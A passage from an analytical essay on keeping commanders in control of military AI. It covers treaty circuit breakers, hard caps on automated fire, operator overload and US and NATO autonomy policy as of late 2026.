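War also has some natural limits on speed that trading lacks. Suppose a radar detects an anti-ship missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. The missile will take 100 seconds to arrive. Knight's router made about 150,000 trades in that much time. A trained officer can use the 100 seconds to check another source of information, provided the equipment is reliable, which it was not on USS Gettysburg.

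A launcher also stops when it runs out of interceptors, even if its software is faulty, so an empty magazine acts as a hard block that needs no setup. Scharre adds that today's automatic defences operate on ships, vehicles and bases where people are present and can physically disable them. A crew supervising a distant weapon would have to rely on a communications link and on software that an enemy might have corrupted.

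These limits are much weaker in cyber warfare, where attacks can travel about as fast as orders to an exchange and a program can repeat them without reloading. They are also weaker for large swarms, because a thousand drones with one warhead each can make a thousand attacks. The market comparison is therefore more convincing for computer networks and swarms than for a few ships with small magazines and crews aboard.

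### A circuit breaker for the battlefield

Kyle Brown, a US Army officer, and Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, who have both worked in finance, propose replacing the missing arbiter with a treaty. The treaty, described in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, would require every country to build a circuit breaker into its military AI, including both autonomous weapons and systems that only advise commanders.

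Brown and colleagues include advisory systems because commanders with only minutes to respond may defer to the machine. A system designed to win may also recommend escalation because escalating looks like the best immediate move, even if it leads to a wider war. Human approval would then delay the escalation without preventing it.

The breaker would depend on an "escalation metric" that measured how quickly a conflict was growing. It could track increases in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive operations by AI systems on all sides. Surveillance would continue, so commanders could follow events while deciding what to do.

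Brown and colleagues give no formula for the metric, and how well the breaker works depends heavily on how the metric is defined. Suppose the breaker triggers when a force grows by more than 20 percent in a day. An attacker whose force grows by 15 percent a day will double it in five days without triggering the breaker. A limit on total numbers would catch this attacker, but it might also leave a defender unable to respond to a large invasion.

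They recognise that an aggressor could benefit by staying below the threshold. In response, they propose making the metric sensitive to subtler forms of aggression and letting defenders respond in proportion. They also accept that preventing a larger war might mean short-term defeats for the defender.

The exception for defenders could bring the original problem back. In the cyber example, each program is responding to an attack, so both countries could claim the exception. An aggressor might also trigger the breaker on purpose. For instance, it could seize an island and then open a minor front elsewhere so that the pause protects its gain. One commenter on the SEC's 2010 rules similarly worried that a trader could disturb one more security to change which cancellation threshold applied.

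Commanders who saw a pause coming might also attack early, much as investors rush to sell before a trading halt.

Brown and colleagues concede that combat has no central control. The New York Stock Exchange can halt trading without asking each trader, but an army would have to install a circuit breaker in its own weapons and leave it connected. The two sides would also need the same data to trigger it. An exchange records every trade, but armies hide their numbers and may try to deceive each other's sensors.

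Verification is the hardest part. Brown and colleagues cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical stocks and factories, as a precedent for cooperation, but they do not explain how anyone would check a circuit breaker. Inspectors can confirm that a country has destroyed a chemical stockpile, but a country could change a weapon's software an hour after they left. Letting inspectors read the software could also reveal how the weapon behaves, which an enemy could exploit.

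Armed forces could put the circuit breaker in a separate component and show inspectors only that part, just as trading firms can keep their risk limits outside the AI. But the component would work only if it stayed connected to the weapons during a war. Knight had a $2 million limit, but the limit could not stop the firm's trades.

Watching the other side's behaviour is more promising, because surveillance would continue during a pause and each country could see whether attacks had stopped. But the circuit breaker would apply only to AI systems, and a drone may look the same whether a program or a distant pilot controls it. A country that kept attacking could therefore claim that people had taken over.

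Verification therefore seems implausible for a treaty covering every military AI system. A narrower agreement might work if both sides could observe compliance. For example, it could ban all armed unmanned vessels from a particular stretch of sea, whether a person or software was steering them.

### What governments agreed in November 2026

Even a general treaty on autonomous weapons is some way off. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 member states, ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate such a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the members gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument but put off deciding whether it would be legally binding.

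The convention works by consensus, so a few countries could block a mandate that most supported. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the final text used "elaborate" instead. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate and renewed its call for binding rules. Since countries could not agree on the word "negotiate", they would probably find it much harder to agree on a formula for escalation.

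Scharre holds that each military must build its own safeguards. Doing so requires no treaty or inspectors, and every country already has reason to avoid shooting down its own aircraft. These safeguards work best against failures like Knight's, in which one side's system goes wrong. They offer less protection against a flash war, because a country can slow its own weapons but not its enemy's.

Armed forces already face this trade-off when they decide what an unmanned vehicle should do if it loses contact with its controllers. Scharre describes three settings. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may look for new targets. A country can choose the fail-safe setting on its own, but an enemy who knows about it can jam the vehicle's radio to prevent it from attacking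 anything new.

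## Could commanders keep operational decisions while machines run engagements?

Armed forces can limit their own weapons without an enemy's agreement, just as a trading firm can limit its own programs without waiting for the exchange. The failures in trading and air defence suggest three conditions that those limits must meet if commanders are to leave engagements to machines and still run the campaign:

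- The machines' effects stay within limits that people set in advance and connect to the weapons, unlike the $2 million limit that Knight never linked to its orders.
- A running total of what the machines have done reaches the commander in time to change the plan.
- Someone other than the operator controls the limits, since Two Sigma's experience suggests how much can go wrong when one employee can change a system alone.

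All three conditions are harder to meet in war. Software can count shots, hours and square kilometres, but a battery that stays within a limit of two shots might hit two decoys or two airliners. Reports may not get through when an enemy jams radios. The operator may also be the only person who can see that a limit has become dangerous.

### How much harm before someone stops it

A simple model shows what the limits have to do. When an automated system goes wrong, the harm it does before it stops is

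the smaller of C and r × (time to notice + time to decide + time to halt)

where C is a hard cap on the system's actions or losses and r is the rate at which they mount up. Knight had no working cap, so its loss depended on the rate and the time. It lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, stopping ten minutes sooner would have saved about $100 million.

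Suppose a missile battery starts firing at friendly aircraft at a rate of four shots a minute. Its crew needs 30 seconds to notice, 45 seconds to decide and 15 seconds to halt the system. In those 90 seconds the battery fires six times. If each authorisation from an officer covers only two shots, the battery fires twice and then waits for another authorisation.

The same cap could let missiles through in a real attack. Suppose six missiles arrive and the battery has 90 seconds to engage them. Without a cap it can fire at all six, but with a cap of two and an officer who takes 30 seconds to renew the authorisation after each pair of shots, it can fire at only four. The officer could avoid the pause by starting each renewal when the previous pair of shots begins, but would then be working without a break and approving the next shots before seeing what the last ones hit.

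Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on how often the alarms are false. Assume that every shot hits its target and that the officer recognises a false alarm after two shots. The cap then saves four friendly aircraft in each false alarm and lets two missiles through in each real attack. If p is the share of alarms that are false, and losing an aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through, the cap reduces the total harm when

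4p > 2(1 − p)

which is true when more than a third of alarms are false. If a missile that gets through does ten times as much harm as the loss of an aircraft, more than 83 percent of alarms would have to be false.

Choosing the cap is therefore an operational decision. It depends on how many missiles the enemy has left, how many friendly aircraft are flying and what the battery is protecting. A commander might reasonably set a cap of two during a quiet week and remove it before an expected barrage. Commanders made a similar choice badly in 2003, when they picked Patriot's firing mode. The calculation also assumes that an officer can recognise a false alarm within 30 seconds. The officers on USS Gettysburg failed to do this when more than one of their information sources was not working.

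The cap also has to cover the whole force. If 50 batteries share a software fault and each is capped at two shots, they can make 100 mistaken shots without any battery exceeding its cap. A shared cap of ten would prevent 90 of those shots, but the batteries would need working communications to keep count. The commander could instead divide the allowance beforehand, but then a battery under attack might use up its share while others had shots to spare.

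### What overloaded people do

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, doubt that people can do their part in such a system. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, they criticise the assumption that people and AI working together will outperform either alone. They accept, for the sake of argument, that human judgement has qualities machines lack, but argue that people cannot use those qualities when decisions arrive too quickly.

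The title comes from an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they start hiding chocolates in their mouths and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

Hill and Gerras expect something similar in a war between large automated forces. Sensors and unmanned weapons will produce more decisions, each dependent on others made elsewhere. People will fall behind, and every delay will make the next recommendation more out of date. Their colleagues will be too busy to help, and giving up goes against military culture, so they will improvise. Hill and Gerras describe three ways they might do it.

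Commanders may approve a group of recommendations at once without knowing what each involves. They may defer to the machine and skip required checks. Or they may change the system's parameters without permission, such as by marking decisions as less urgent, asking for shorter summaries, or letting the machine handle more cases by itself. Each of these eases the commander's workload, and the organisation can still claim that a human is in the loop. But each may create a larger problem elsewhere, because other parts of the system rely on the original settings.

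The military evidence cited is two accounts by Israeli users of Lavender, a system that reportedly selected bombing targets in Gaza. One, an intelligence officer, said that the targets never ended and that another 36,000 were waiting. The other reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human". Even at that pace, one person would need 200 hours to review 36,000 targets.

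Two accounts cannot show how most officers would behave, but people in calmer jobs have bundled decisions, altered parameters and deferred to machines. Citigroup's trader overrode hundreds of soft warnings with one click, and the bank's traders repeatedly changed their own size limits without the required approval. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the machine's classification. These dangers are therefore realistic, even though Hill and Gerras present them as predictions.

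The objection is strongest against a system in which a person approves every engagement, as Scharre recommends. Someone who favours leaving engagements to machines could partly agree with it. When machines run the engagements, a commander deliberately authorises many at once, within limits that everyone knows beforehand. This is safer than an exhausted officer secretly approving them in batches.

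But the commander can then become the bottleneck. Suppose a commander directs 50 automated units, each needing a new task every five hours. That requires ten operational decisions an hour. If each takes ten minutes, the commander can make only six an hour, and after six hours 24 units are waiting for orders. The commander can delegate some decisions to subordinates, give broader orders that last longer, or accept whatever the planning software suggests. Participants in the war games for the CSBA proposal tended to accept the software's suggestions, although each turn represented at least two hours.

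Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons able to make lethal decisions without human intervention are probably inevitable. The overload alone doesn't make them inevitable, because an armed force could also use fewer machines at once, or slow them down, if it judged losing speed to be less harmful than losing control. Hill and Gerras think the loss of speed would be too harmful in a high-intensity war.

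### Small engagements with large consequences

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), the international relations specialist James Johnson argues that confining AI to tactical tasks will do little to contain its strategic effects. The OODA loop, devised by the American military theorist John Boyd, is the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson considers orientation the most important part, because that is when people use their experience, culture and knowledge of the wider situation to work out what they are seeing. Many people instead treat the loop as a race to finish the cycle before the enemy does.

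Johnson argues that machines cannot do this reliably in war. Automation works best when the information is good and the judgement is fairly predictable. Shooting down a missile heading for a ship can meet both conditions, but working out why a foreign patrol has crossed a border usually doesn't.

The boundary between tactical and strategic decisions can also break down because each affects the other. Commanders rely on information from tactical machines, and may think they are making an independent judgement when software has already selected what they see. Tactical actions can affect strategy too. Johnson, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, points out that small disputes can have strategic consequences because states are closely connected and react to what they think others intend. Using force changes the politics of a war, which in turn changes how each side uses force.

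This exposes a weakness in the harm model, which counts shots. Capping a battery at two shots doesn't limit what follows if one of them destroys a neutral country's airliner. The commander could lose control of the campaign even if all three conditions held.

People also cause such incidents. The crew of USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting correct information from Aegis, so keeping people in charge of engagements doesn't prevent tactical mistakes from having wider consequences either. Johnson's case therefore depends on people being better than machines at noticing when an ordinary engagement has become politically dangerous. That seems plausible for an officer with time and a clear picture of the situation, but much less so for one who has ten seconds to decide from what a screen shows.

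A commander could respond by varying the limits from place to place. Machines might fire freely at missiles over open sea but need a person's approval for every shot near a neutral border or a civilian air route. This protects only against dangers that someone foresaw when setting the limits.

Better information could also tempt senior officers to take back decisions they had delegated. Johnson raises the prospect of "tactical generals", who use their view of the battlefield to direct small units themselves. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, which builds on Johnson's argument, suggests that commanders with so much data will have to reconsider how they distribute authority. A commander needs the running totals to control the campaign, but one who spends the day watching individual engagements has less time to do so.

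Hill and Gerras think people are too slow to supervise engagements closely, while Johnson thinks engagements need human judgement. Both could be right, in which case there would be no safe place to divide the work between commanders and machines in a fast, politically sensitive war.

### Commanders who train their algorithms

Clint Hinote, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, makes the fullest case for combining human and machine command in *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (2024). He proposes that commanders and their staffs train "command algorithms" through thousands of simulations before a war. The algorithms would learn what the commander wants in far more detail than a written order can convey. Subordinates would carry copies, so they could keep following the commander's intent if the enemy cut their communications.

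Hinote sets out who should make each kind of decision, and expects some of these ideas to prove wrong.

| Decision | Who would make it |
|---|---|
| Whether to go to war | People |
| Whether to use lethal force, and where, when and under what rules | People |
| Which strategy or tactic to use | People and machines together |
| What counts as a target | Machines, with a human veto |
| Which weapon to use on which target | Machines, with a human veto |
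| Whether conditions have changed, and what new actions to suggest | Machines |
| Whether to adopt the new actions | People and machines together |
| Whether to stop early | People |
| Whether an algorithm is misbehaving | People |

Hinote would address overload by giving people a different job. Being "inside the loop" would matter more than approving each decision or watching for ones to veto. Hinote uses the phrase to mean noticing when an algorithm departs from the commander's intent and correcting it while it continues to fight. For example, an algorithm might overestimate its chance of success and use up scarce missiles too quickly. Staff would need to spot this and adjust the calculation. Hinote suggests separate evaluation algorithms could help them.

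Hinote considers an on/off switch a poor remedy. Staff who turned off the algorithms would have to run the battle by hand, more slowly than before and probably with less practice. If they are therefore reluctant to halt a faulty system, it will run longer, which increases the time in the harm model and makes the hard cap more important.

Adjusting an algorithm during a battle resembles the third kind of improvisation that Hill and Gerras fear, but Hinote's staff would have permission, training and detailed knowledge of what the commander wanted. Giving operators these tools still conflicts with the condition that someone else controls the limits. Armed forces could reduce this problem by letting staff change how an algorithm chose among permitted targets, while allowing only headquarters to raise the number of shots or extend the area. FMSB similarly recommends keeping a trading firm's risk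 limits outside its AI.

Hinote's example of a war over Taiwan includes an automatic check of this kind. Two command posts lose contact with headquarters, and each believes it is now in charge. A missile unit receives different firing orders from them, and its algorithm rejects both. This alerts the command posts, which then sort out who is in charge. The check stops the action and shows people why, while Knight's 97 emails about Power Peg did neither.

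In another of Hinote's examples, the commanders' shared map shows ten times as many targets as anyone expected. The cause could be a real invasion, decoys or faulty data. An algorithm set to attack a fixed share of the targets would fire ten times as often. The fund company made the same mistake in 2010 when it tied its selling to trading volume. A limit on the number of shots would give staff time to find the cause.

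Hinote's reply to Johnson's kind of objection is weaker. Algorithms given the commander's aims in detail may avoid some politically damaging attacks, but they can learn only from situations that someone thought to simulate. Hinote acknowledges a precarious period when an algorithm first runs in a real battle. People can quickly check whether software has matched aircraft to refuelling tankers sensibly, but they have no similar way to check its advice on a radio-jamming contest they cannot picture.

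Hinote also doesn't reserve the operational level for people. Algorithms would help a theatre commander set targeting priorities and help the defence secretary divide scarce forces among commands, which are decisions about which engagements to seek and what forces to commit to them. Under this proposal, people stay responsible at every level but share the work with algorithms at nearly all of them. Hinote therefore defends human command, but not a clean split between operational decisions and engagements.

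Practice in Ukraine is even further from that split. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, but a typical strike with a small piloted drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine's Delta software combines information from many sensors and keeps drones out of each other's way. Software has therefore taken over part of the coordination above the individual strike, while people still conduct most strikes themselves.

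### US and NATO policy in late 2026

Neither American nor NATO policy assigns engagements to machines and operational decisions to people. The main US rules, in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, designers must allow both commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement. The directive doesn't specify how commanders and operators should divide that judgement.

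Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version added a flowchart for approving new weapons and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on developing them. According to Just Security, some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are used semi-autonomously only because doctrine and policy require it. Such a rule is more like a soft warning than a hard block, because someone under pressure could ignore it.

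The directive was still current in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On June 5, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update it, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. Senator Gallego (2026) asked in a letter how the update would prevent friendly fire and questioned whether 90 days was enough to analyse the risks.

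The memorandum holds commanders accountable at every level and requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to follow what a system does and what results, and to step in to correct it. This covers part of what a commander needs, but it sets no cap and no deadline for the correction to work. Knight's staff could also watch their router, and they eventually stopped it. The memorandum also bars suppliers from being able to disable a system that the armed forces depend on. That protects troops from losing a weapon in battle, but it means any independent control over the limits has to come from within the government.

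CSIS wants the update to count software that chooses targets and assigns weapons to them as an autonomous weapon, rather than covering only drones and missiles. It argues that people read the directive as a rule about the weapon that strikes, although this software can also decide what to strike. The change would close an important gap, because a planning system could otherwise choose hundreds of engagements while each weapon it used remained semi-autonomous.

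American targeting doctrine may be moving the same way. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) describes a revised doctrine under which people initiate actions now but AI may later initiate them under human control. The article is a weak source for American doctrine because it is a Russian state media report based on Western coverage of an internal Pentagon document, though it also quotes a spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff discussing the revision.

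Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organisation to use such systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new command should reach initial capability by October 1, 2027. Owen West, a Marine Corps veteran who once traded energy at Goldman Sachs, leads the project to create it. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned forces, and the mission statement doesn't mention which decisions commanders will keep.

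NATO's agreed principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, as The Cove reports. *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, a white paper published in March 2026, gives more practical advice and tells commanders that AI should support human decisions, not replace them (Chochtoulas and Nayyar, 2026). It has less authority because it does not represent NATO policy. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a military research centre linked to NATO, published it as "food for thought".

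AI support for commanders can range from drawing maps to choosing targets. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future capabilities, is working on a targeting project meant to help NATO "sense, decide and act at machine speed". The NATO C2COE, which specialises in command and control, has helped write a paper on how people and machines can work together at the operational level. Both efforts bring AI into decisions that a trading-style division of labour would leave to commanders.
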